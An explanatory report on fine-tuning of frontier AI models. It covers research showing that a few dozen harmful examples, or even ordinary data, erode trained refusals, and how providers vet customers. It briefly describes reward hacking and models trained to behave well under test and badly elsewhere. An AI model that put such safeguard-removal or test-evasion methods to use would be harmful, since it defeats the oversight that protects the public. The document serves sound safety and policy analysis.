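# Vetted and trusted-customer access to fine-tuning of frontier AI models

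## What is fine-tuning, and why would a developer vet the customers who ask for it?

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. Companies use it to make a general-purpose model write in a house style, keep to a fixed format, or handle a narrow task such as matching clauses between contracts. The same training can weaken the model's safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful use. This risk matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable available at the time, because they would be most useful to someone who wants to do harm. To reduce the risk, a developer can reserve fine-tuning for customers whose identity, organisation and purpose it has checked, or have its own staff do the training under contract.

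### How hosted fine-tuning works

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training and determine what text the model produces for a given input. Developers of closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, keep the weights private because anyone with a copy can run and retrain the model unobserved. Hosted fine-tuning lets customers adapt a closed model by training it on the provider's computers, without receiving the weights.

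Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the manual for the service on its cloud platform, describes the steps. The customer prepares a file of examples, chooses a base model and uploads the file. The service checks the file's format and size and requires at least ten examples. Microsoft recommends starting with 50 good ones and says that successful projects usually need hundreds or thousands. The job then waits in a queue and takes minutes to hours to run. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. Other methods retrain a full copy of the model. Either way, the customer gets what AWS's *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* calls a "private version" of the model.

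In the last step, deployment, the provider gives the tuned model its own address, and the customer's software sends requests there as it would to any other model. The provider keeps the weights. For example, AWS's *Encryption of custom models* states that Amazon stores and manages its customers' tuned models. A provider of hosted fine-tuning therefore receives the training data, runs the training, and handles every later request to the tuned model. A developer that publishes its weights for download has none of these opportunities to intervene.

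### Learning from examples and learning from scores

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Microsoft illustrates it with a chatbot that is accurate but sarcastic. Each example contains a plain question and a sarcastic but accurate reply. When asked how far the Earth is from the Sun, for instance, the chatbot answers about 93 million miles and adds, "Just a quick drive, really." Training adjusts the model's weights to make such replies more probable. With enough examples, the model also uses this tone to answer questions that weren't in the training data.

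In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the answers that score well. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses the example of an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must put plus, minus, times or divide between the digits 1 to 9, in order, to make 100. The customer supplies the puzzle and, in a separate field for the grader, a solution (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 × 9). The grader can be a text comparison, another language model with scoring instructions, or a program that the customer writes.

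The puzzle has other solutions, such as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 × 8 + 9, and their score depends on the grader. A grader that compares the answer with the stored text would give this one zero, while a program that does the sum would give it full marks. The model learns whatever earns a high score, including ways of scoring well without doing the task, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. In supervised fine-tuning, a provider can therefore learn much of what a customer is teaching a model from the file of examples, but in reinforcement fine-tuning it has to read the grader as well.

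### Why training can undo a refusal

A newly trained language model has broad abilities but no built-in habit of refusing requests. Developers later train it to refuse, often with the same supervised technique, by showing it dangerous requests paired with polite refusals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that current safety training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo that training.

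Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer. In their tests, the safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 opened its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers forced it to open with an apology and a refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening, and it tends to do so. Later fine-tuning can undo that change just as easily, and Qi and colleagues observed that it altered the first few tokens far more than the rest.

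This explanation is probably incomplete. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a 2026 paper, lists two competing explanations for why fine-tuning on even harmless data weakens a model's refusals: safety training may itself be brittle, or the model may tend to revert to its behavior from before that training.

A clever prompt can also get a model to answer a request it should refuse, but the prompt leaves the weights unchanged. Its effect ends with the conversation, and the developer can train the model to resist the trick once it is known. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later request from anyone the customer allows to use the model, without the need for a special prompt. Microsoft (2026) recommends fine-tuning to business customers for a similar reason, saying that training, unlike prompting, changes a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning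 does not alter the separate filters that check requests and answers from outside the model, but those filters have more to catch when the model has stopped refusing.

### The 2023 experiments

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat using the weights Meta had released. To measure safety, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid. GPT-4, a stronger model, graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade.

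One group of experiments simulated a customer who trains on harmful material to remove the safeguards. None of that material overlapped with the test requests. The other group simulated an ordinary customer who trains on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular public collections of everyday instructions and answers.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
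| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 10 harmful examples | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 100 harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (ordinary) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (ordinary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca (ordinary) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly (ordinary) | 0.6% | 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because the standing instructions to the model differed between data sets.)

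The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. The tuned models kept their ordinary abilities, so the loss of refusals was not a side effect of breaking the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened refusals much less, but it did so in every case, and a customer with no reason to test for this would not notice. The harmfulness rate measures how often a model complied with harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues concede that it does not capture how much practical harm an answer could do. A GPT-3.5 Turbo without refusals was of little use to a serious attacker, but a much more capable model with the same change would be more useful.

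In January 2024 the same team restated the results for policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a brief for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) stress that companies spend heavily on safeguards that a customer can remove for very little money. They also argue that the training removes restraint rather than teaching new harmful skills, since the tuned models answered kinds of request that the training had never covered. From this they conclude that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carries much the same risk as one whose weights anyone can download.

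That conclusion holds for how easily the refusals can be removed. It is too strong for what happens afterward, because the provider of a hosted model can still monitor the tuned version and switch it off, while nobody can recall a downloaded file. The mitigations in the brief cover the training data, the model and its outputs, but none concerns who the customer is.

Both models in the study now belong to an earlier generation, so the 2023 percentages should not be read as rates for any current product. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and customers' fine-tuned versions of it, and OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning altogether. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models and found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless samples could still compromise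 their safety training, though results varied widely between models and some older attacks were no longer effective.

### Where a provider can step in

A company that sells hosted fine-tuning can control who uses it, what data goes into the training, and what happens to the finished model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests screening users, running classifiers over their data sets to find harmful patterns, and comparing the model before and after tuning to see whether it has become less safe or gained suspicious new abilities. Because the tuned model stays on the provider's machines, the provider can also monitor its use and withdraw it.

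Controls on data and training help, but only partly. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into the harmful data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate after tuning dropped from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still more than ten times the starting rate. OpenAI's screening at the time flagged none of their 100 harmful examples. A stricter filter would have caught those, but no filter for harmful content will stop the Alpaca or Dolly datasets, because they contain nothing that a reasonable reviewer would reject. Tests of the finished model can also miss problems, since a customer can train a model to behave well under test and badly elsewhere.

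The content of a data set is therefore an unreliable guide to what its owner wants. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes customer checks for AI tools that design proteins, because of a similar problem. It argues that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a new protein will be dangerous, so a provider should also ask whether it trusts the person designing it. The proposal is about the use of specialised biology tools, but its reasoning applies to fine-tuning too. When inspecting the material leaves doubt, information about the customer can settle some of it.

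### Identity, intent and the case for vetting

In a know-your-customer check, a seller verifies who a customer is and judges the risk of serving them. The term comes from banking, and GovAI's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed extending the practice to companies that rent out computing power for training AI.

Such checks involve two tasks. Identity vetting means checking that a person or organisation is who they say they are. Intent vetting means judging whether the customer's stated purpose is legitimate and likely to be the real one. Documents or a trusted third party can often establish identity, but intent is much harder to vet, partly because it requires predicting what the customer will do. An employee of a genuine biotechnology company may give a true name, a true employer and a false reason for wanting the model, and an honest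 customer may change plans after approval. Feldman and colleagues would therefore keep comparing the declared purpose with actual use. In their example, sequences that resemble viral proteins are consistent with a researcher's declared work on influenza vaccines, but would need explaining if the customer had signed up to study mitochondrial genomes.

Deterrence is the most obvious benefit of vetting. A customer who has given a real name and employer stands to lose access, reputation and possibly more by misusing the model. The strength of the deterrent depends on where else the customer can go. Feldman and colleagues want providers to share lists of the people and institutions they have cut off, because otherwise a customer banned from one service could open an account with another the same day. Even with a shared list, a banned customer can still use models that anyone can download, so vetting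 for a closed model only restricts access to whatever that model does better than the open ones.

Vetting also makes misuse traceable. Monitoring can show that an account is doing something alarming, but if the account belongs to an invented person, there is nobody to question or report. Identity checks need monitoring too, because, as Feldman and colleagues point out, a check without monitoring will miss a customer who turns to misuse gradually. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would require identity, logging and the power to revoke access for the most capable systems, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party.

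Vetting also reduces the number of customers a developer has to review, a reason that gets less attention but may be the most practical. Human reviewers are good at ambiguous cases, but they are slow, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that their work is hard to scale. They can more easily review a few hundred known organisations than everyone who signs up through an open page. Identity checks also make it harder for one person to open many accounts, which matters because automated monitoring can miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts.

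These arguments for vetting rest on reasoning about incentives. Feldman and colleagues propose a design without testing it, and the Frontier Model Forum describes what developers might do without measuring how much misuse it prevents. The drawbacks are easier to see, since vetting adds steps for legitimate researchers and reduces privacy for everyone who applies. Vetting also does almost nothing to prevent the accidental loss of safety measures, which was half of the 2023 results. Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model for a school app without realising that the process has removed safety measures. That company would pass any check of identity or intent, because it is real and its purpose is legitimate.

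## Who can fine-tune a frontier model in late 2026?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly offers fine-tuning of its best current models. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers and will stop all new training there in January 2027. The most advanced OpenAI model that customers can still fine-tune is GPT-5, from August 2025, and Microsoft offers this by invitation only. The only version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, that customers can fine-tune dates from March 2024. Amazon and Google also sell fine-tuning of their own models. Custom-model partnerships, in which the developer's staff do the training under contract, are a separate route.

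The table lists the main fine-tuning offers for closed models. The OpenAI row is based on the company's November 2026 schedule, the Microsoft and Amazon rows on their mid-2026 documentation, and the Google row on a May 2026 news report.

| Seller | Tunable model | Method | Open to | Distance from the developer's newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Supervised | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | OpenAI now sells GPT-6.1 |
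| Microsoft | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Reinforcement | Invited customers | Same |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o4-mini | Supervised; reinforcement for o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | Same |
| Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Supervised | Bedrock customers, in one US region | Anthropic has since reached Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite; first-generation Nova Pro, Lite and Micro | Fine-tuning on the customer's data | Bedrock customers | Second generation for Lite only |
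| Google | Gemini | Managed fine-tuning | Enterprise customers | Unclear |

### How OpenAI opened fine-tuning and then closed it

For almost three years, OpenAI sold fine-tuning to nearly anyone who would pay. In August 2023 it launched a self-serve service for GPT-3.5, which let customers start training jobs without talking to staff. OpenAI later reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. It was more careful with GPT-4. In November 2023 it announced an experimental programme to which developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 could apply, and it made wider access depend on improvements in the quality and safety of the results.

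The next flagship, GPT-4o, had a much shorter fine-tuning trial. OpenAI tested it for a couple of months with a few "trusted partners" and then opened it to developers on every paid tier, according to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). Training cost $25 per million tokens. One of the partners, the software company Cosine, trained GPT-4o on examples of engineers at work and scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, which was the best result at the time. So in August 2024 a customer needed little more than a paid account to retrain one of the strongest models available. OpenAI described two safeguards, automated safety tests of the tuned models and monitoring of how customers used them.

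Reinforcement fine-tuning followed a similar path. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI introduced it in a research programme in December 2024 and later opened it to customers for o4-mini, a small reasoning model.

The models available for fine-tuning then fell behind the models OpenAI sold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide still listed the GPT-4.1 family for supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o for fine-tuning on images, and o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning. It listed no GPT-5 series model, although GPT-5 was by then a year old. Self-serve customers had lost the ability to fine-tune frontier models well before OpenAI announced that it would end the service.

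That announcement came on 7 May 2026. OpenAI is withdrawing the right to start new training jobs in steps:

- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not begin.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train another.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will not be able to start new jobs either.

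Customers can keep using a tuned model after these dates, but only until OpenAI retires its base model. In May, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini still had no retirement date, but customers in the developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* were already asking whether the money they had spent on training would be wasted. In October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with their tuned versions. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers cannot fine-tune it.

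OpenAI had scheduled o4-mini, the only model on its own service that supported reinforcement fine-tuning, to shut down on 23 October 2026. Active customers therefore lost that method more than two months before the general cut-off.

OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning"; the quoted passage does not mention safety.

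The order of the cut-offs fits that explanation. OpenAI first turned away people who had never used the service, then people who had stopped using it, without asking either group who they were or what they wanted to train. A malicious customer who was already active in May could keep training for another eight months. A company worried mainly about misuse would more likely have started with the riskiest customers or the most capable models.

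The stated reason, falling demand, explains why OpenAI would close an old service, but not why it never added GPT-5 to the service while Microsoft was testing GPT-5 tuning with its own customers. One customer in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought the company might be saving money, and another suggested that it lacked spare computing power. These are outsiders' guesses, but they are plausible, since a provider has to keep thousands of little-used tuned models ready to run.

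Some specialists think OpenAI is right about demand. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss sees customers splitting into two groups. A few firms with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever. Most others now improve their products by changing the prompts, tools and tests around a model, without training the model itself. If Voss is right, the customers who still want to fine-tune a strong model are few, well funded and easy to identify, so vetting them would take much less work than vetting the thousands who signed up after 2023.

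### GPT-5 by invitation from Microsoft

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform and runs its own fine-tuning service for them, now called Foundry. OpenAI's wind-down did not end that service, so a model can be closed to fine-tuning at OpenAI but still open to it at Microsoft.

In December 2025, Alicia Frame of Microsoft described a private preview of "agentic" reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 and the weaker o4-mini in *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025*. This method lets the model call the customer's own software tools while it works on a training problem. Customers asked for access through a form. Ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, without the tools, was also in private preview, and Microsoft warned in May 2026 that it "might not be available in your subscription".

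At the end of that month Microsoft (2026) moved the ordinary version to what it calls gated general availability. "General availability" normally means that a product has left testing and that any customer can buy it. This version has left testing and comes with a contractual service guarantee, but only approved customers can get it. Microsoft told customers to request access through its model catalogue. In its manual, Microsoft describes access as "by invitation only" and refers interested customers to their account team, the sales and support staff for larger clients.

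Neither the announcement nor the manual gives any criteria for approval. The announcement promises "stronger compliance guarantees", but these are Microsoft's assurances to customers about the service, not checks on how customers use it. Microsoft used similarly open wording when it began selling access to GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Customers had to register, and Microsoft said it would decide who got access using its "eligibility criteria", which the GPT-5 announcement did not spell out.

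Invited customers can fine-tune GPT-5, which is not OpenAI's newest model. GPT-5.6 went on general sale in Foundry in July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), and OpenAI now recommends GPT-6.1 to customers who still use GPT-5. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its own service on 11 December 2026, but in June Microsoft planned to keep it until February 2027. Under that plan, OpenAI will have stopped selling the only model of its GPT-5 generation that anyone can fine-tune some weeks before Microsoft does.

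Microsoft supports older models for longer than OpenAI does. Its June schedule lets existing customers train GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the tuned models until October 2027. A tuned GPT-4.1 can therefore remain in use nine months longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI. Customers cannot move a tuned model between the two companies because they never hold its weights, but they can train a new one on the same data. For new customers, Microsoft planned to end training when each base model retired, which for these models meant October 2026.

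Those dates may have changed. In February 2026 Microsoft gave new customers until 31 March to start fine-tuning GPT-4o, but by June it had scheduled the model to retire in October. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*, based on the live schedule in early December, lists the oldest version of GPT-4o as retiring in January 2027, three months later than planned in June. If the other October dates held, GPT-5 is now the only closed-weight OpenAI model that a new Microsoft customer might be able to fine-tune.

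### Claude and Nova on Amazon, Gemini on Google

Anthropic has offered fine-tuning of Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that provides models from several developers. It began as a preview in July 2024 with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family. In *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*, Amazon invited customers to ask "to be considered" by contacting their account team or filing a support ticket. Anthropic and Amazon made the feature generally available on 1 November 2024.

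Anthropic has not opened a newer model than Claude 3 Haiku to fine-tuning on Bedrock. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed it as the only Claude model customers could fine-tune, and only in Amazon's Oregon data centres. Claude 3 Haiku was built to be cheap and fast, and Anthropic already sold stronger Claude models when the fine-tuning preview opened. This offer has the widest gap in the table between what customers can train and what the developer sells.

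When it launched the feature, Anthropic wrote in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's "low risk of harmful outputs". That is a strong claim, given that Qi and colleagues had found a year earlier that even ordinary training data weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Anthropic gave no test results to support it. The figures it published were about usefulness. When it trained Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%.

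The moderation example also shows why screening training data is difficult. A model has to train on insults, threats and explicit content to recognise them, so a filter strict enough to reject such material would have rejected Anthropic's own demonstration. If the filter allowed it, the provider would need some other way to tell a forum moderator from someone who wants a more abusive chatbot.

Amazon is less restrictive with its own Nova models. Bedrock customers can tune Nova 2 Lite and three first-generation text models, Pro, Lite and Micro. The larger Pro can be tuned only in its first-generation version, so here too customers can tune only a smaller model from the newest generation. In December 2025 Amazon introduced Nova Forge, which lets customers start from partly trained versions of Nova and mix their own data with Amazon's. This allows deeper changes than fine-tuning a finished model.

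Google sells fine-tuning through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for machine learning. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini to enterprise customers, but he did not say which versions or on what conditions. The tunable models at OpenAI and Anthropic are old, but that may not be true at Google.

### Is the gate there for business or for safety?

A provider may restrict fine-tuning for commercial reasons, such as wanting large contracts, being short of computing capacity or having an unfinished product. It may also restrict fine-tuning for safety, because of what a customer might do with the tuned model. Both kinds of restriction can exclude the same people, but a commercial one is lifted when capacity grows or testing ends, even if nobody has judged the risk. It can also give access to a dishonest employee of a large client while excluding a two-person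 laboratory with a good reason to apply.

Several of the access restrictions described above seem to be commercial. Amazon and Anthropic lifted theirs on Claude 3 Haiku when the preview ended, as one would expect if they were testing a product. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4o. It also says that some developers can keep a retired model running if they buy dedicated capacity from its sales team, so this access depends on price. The clearest exception is OpenAI's early restriction on fine-tuning GPT-4, because the company listed safety as well as quality among the things that had to improve.

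Microsoft's restriction on fine-tuning GPT-5 is harder to explain. Microsoft kept it after the preview ended, so unfinished software cannot be the only reason. Customers can tune o4-mini by the same reinforcement method without an invitation, which suggests that the restriction is specific to GPT-5. A safety policy could explain this, since a stronger model is more dangerous without its refusals, but so could a shortage of capacity, since a larger model usually takes more computing power to train. In the agentic preview, by contrast, Microsoft restricted both models, so the reason seems to have been the new feature rather than the strength of the model.

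Microsoft refers applicants to an account team, which suggests that it selects customers for commercial reasons. Account teams mainly serve customers who already spend money with Microsoft, and a small firm may not have one. But the same staff could also pass applications to safety reviewers, and a known client with a contract is easier to hold responsible than a stranger. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing what it asks applicants, especially any questions about what they intend to train the model to do. Until it does, "by invitation only" is evidence that Microsoft selects its customers, but not that it does so for safety reasons.

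The age of the tunable models limits the risk more reliably than any of these access restrictions. Someone who removes the refusals from Claude 3 Haiku gets an unrestricted version of a small model from early 2024, and even an invited customer who did the same to GPT-5 would have a model more than a year old. None of the companies has described this lag as a safety policy, and a provider could end it with its next product launch.

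Customers who lose access can turn to open models. Sawers points out that the wind-down does not affect fine-tuning of these models, and both Amazon and Microsoft sell it alongside fine-tuning of closed models. Amazon's list includes seven versions of Meta's Llama, and Microsoft added the Chinese model Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-20B in late 2025. A cloud provider can apply its own rules when customers train these models on its platform, but those rules don't cover customers who download the models and train them elsewhere. Closing a hosted service may therefore move some fine-tuning beyond any provider's control.

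## What do customer checks examine?

Microsoft has not published what it asks companies that want to fine-tune GPT-5. The most detailed public record of customer checks at a frontier developer comes from OpenAI's trusted-access programmes, which give approved customers models that refuse fewer requests than the public versions. The programmes do not cover fine-tuning by customers, but they show what a check on fine-tuning could include.

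OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* combines an application form with the contract that customers accept when they apply. It is for organisations that want to use OpenAI's general-purpose models for work such as vaccine development or genome analysis. OpenAI takes separate applications for GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-science model.

A developer verifies some of the information in an application by comparing it with outside evidence, such as a government register. The rest is attested, meaning that the applicant has declared it to be true and accepted the consequences if it is false. The table applies this distinction to the checks in OpenAI's programmes.

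| What OpenAI wants to know | Evidence | Verified or attested |
|---|---|---|
| Who the applicant is | Government ID, sometimes with a selfie | Verified |
| Whether the organisation exists | Registration or tax records, official documents | Verified |
| Whether the applicant may act for it | Signed declaration, documents on request | Mostly attested |
| What the model is for | Written description | Attested, then judged for plausibility |
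| Whether the customer guards against its own staff | Ticked boxes | Attested |
| How the customer uses the model | Monitoring, reports from the customer | Partly observed |

### A proposed procedure and the tiers in use

In June 2025, policy researchers proposed a procedure for deciding which cyber defenders should get AI models with strong hacking abilities. A defender seeking a high level of access would first apply, describing the intended use and naming the staff who would have access. After know-your-customer checks, which could cover the organisation's legal status, its security practices and the backgrounds of the named staff, the developer would decide whether to authorise the applicant. Approved users would regularly have to prove their identity with a physical security key when they sign in. For the riskiest models, they might have to work at secured terminals inside a controlled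 building.

The researchers suggested that an independent body, rather than the developer, could run the checks. Such a body might know more about the applicant's field, and it would have no conflict of interest when the applicant competes with the developer.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026 and is now part of the Daybreak product line, has similar steps, but OpenAI makes the decision itself. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced more tiers. The highest included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

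The tiers have changed with each generation of models. In June, the top level in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* was a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, McCann (2026), in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, reported a new system of two tiers, Blue and Red. By the end of November, OpenAI offered the following levels of access:

| Level | Who can get it | Main conditions | What it adds |
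|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | No cyber application | Nothing; normal safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, then a review | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, with some exceptions | Separate approval, company-managed sign-in | Fewer refusals on the newest general models; access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
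| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations approved for this model | By default, API requests only from approved network addresses | Access to GPT-6 Cyber |

Even the Red tier keeps some safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise allows more detailed answers on sensitive biology but still blocks those associated with weapons. It is for selected institutions that already have contracts with the company.

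### Who is applying, and does the organisation exist?

The biology form requires "verifiable identity" and affiliation but does not explain how OpenAI verifies them. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a general check for customers whose software connects to its models. Some models are available only after this check. Anyone asked to prove their identity must photograph an original, physical government ID and may also have to take a selfie to compare with the ID photo. OpenAI rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs.

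One person can verify only one account or organisation. When OpenAI introduced the check in April 2025, one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current, stricter rule makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new company name, unless someone else lends their ID.

OpenAI asks an organisation for its legal name, address and official documents, and sometimes a tax or registration number. It may compare these with government records and screen the organisation for legal and other risks. Companies applying for Daybreak go through a "Know Your Business" check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona emails the contact named in the application, and OpenAI does its own review of eligibility and suitability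 after the check is complete.

These checks can establish that a real person holds a genuine document and that a registered company exists. They reveal much less about what the company does, since a shell company can have valid registration papers. They also reveal little about the colleagues who will use the model after one person has applied. The June 2025 proposal would narrow that gap with background checks on named staff. OpenAI's biology terms mention background checks only as something the customer might do "where appropriate".

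Verification can also fail, so a "verified" label is only as reliable as the seller's process was at the time of the check. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Daybreak Blue accounts, removed access from the affected users and asked them to reapply. It said the error was its own but did not say how many accounts were affected.

### May the applicant act for the organisation?

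Someone who works for a real laboratory may still lack the authority to sign it up. On the biology form, applicants declare that they have authority to sign and have obtained every internal approval the project needs. The declaration gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that a manager or safety committee knows about the project. For API verification, OpenAI may ask for information showing that the applicant is authorised.

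Daybreak adds a technical check. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator of the company's OpenAI account must approve and submit it. This is fairly good evidence that the request comes from someone the company trusts with its account, but weaker evidence that the company's leadership has agreed to the work, because the administrator may be an IT manager who knows little about it.

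### Is the stated purpose genuine?

Biology applicants must describe a research purpose that is consistent with their institution's mission. Acceptable purposes range from drug development and public health to regulatory work and supervised teaching. After approval, the customer may use the programme only for the activities described in its application. OpenAI can therefore use the written purpose to help decide whether to grant access, and later compare it with the customer's behaviour.

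OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar review, in which staff consider whether an applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, suitable oversight of its research and the ability to control who gets access. For Daybreak, OpenAI also considers whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so it judges usefulness as well as honesty.

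Comparing a customer's stated purpose with their organization's mission can expose an implausible request, such as a marketing agency asking for help growing viruses. The comparison is much less effective against a dishonest employee of a genuine virology institute, because the institute's mission makes a false purpose more convincing.

Identity is easier to check than intentions because governments keep independent records of who people and companies are, but not of what they intend to do. A reviewer can look for signs that a project is real, such as earlier publications or a grant, but what an organisation has done doesn't show what one of its members will do next.

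In cybersecurity, even the request may not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's onboarding guide suggests that newly approved customers test their access by asking for a working demonstration of an attack on a known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. A security team could use the result to confirm that its repair works, but a criminal could use it to attack a website that hasn't been repaired. Whether the request is legitimate depends on who owns the target and whether they have given permission, and OpenAI leaves the customer responsible for staying within those limits.

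OpenAI has written that it wants to grant cyber access through objective and increasingly automated criteria, with fewer manual decisions. Software can compare a passport photograph with a selfie or look up a company number. It is much less clear how software would establish that a system's owner has consented to a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the system. Automation may therefore make the process faster mainly by giving more weight to identity. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work alongside other safeguards.

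### How secure is the customer?

An approved organisation can be honest and still contain a dishonest employee, or lose a password to a thief. The biology form therefore includes a set of statements about internal controls, which the applicant ticks. They cover:

- rules on misconduct and ways to report it, such as an anonymous channel;
- basic protection against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, splitting sensitive duties between people, and background checks where appropriate;
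- a named person who is responsible for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

A ticked box is weak evidence that a control works. A company can have a reporting channel that nobody uses, or review access only once a year and leave a former employee with access for months. OpenAI can ask for documents before or after approval, but the form does not require an independent audit. The named person is the easiest answer to check, because OpenAI can contact them and ask what they do. The GPT-Rosalind application, OpenAI's *Request access*, covers much the same controls. Applicants certify their answers and then complete a government ID and business check, which verifies who they are more than how they run their laboratory.

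Daybreak relies partly on controls that OpenAI can test for itself. An individual applicant needs a paid account with extra sign-in protection and a physical security key, a small device that proves its owner is present. OpenAI checks for these before checking the applicant's identity. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, so OpenAI can tell a physical key from a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager. Red organisations must enforce single sign-on, which puts staff access under one company-managed login system.

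Such controls make a stolen password of little use, but they don't stop an approved user from misusing the model or passing its answers to somebody else.

### What does the customer promise?

Under the biology contract, the customer guarantees that its application answers are true "in all respects" and must tell OpenAI when anything material changes. A false answer or a failure to report a change counts as a serious breach of contract. The person who signs declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable inquiry. An employee who passes on a colleague's false statement in good faith may therefore have made a truthful declaration and still put the company in breach.

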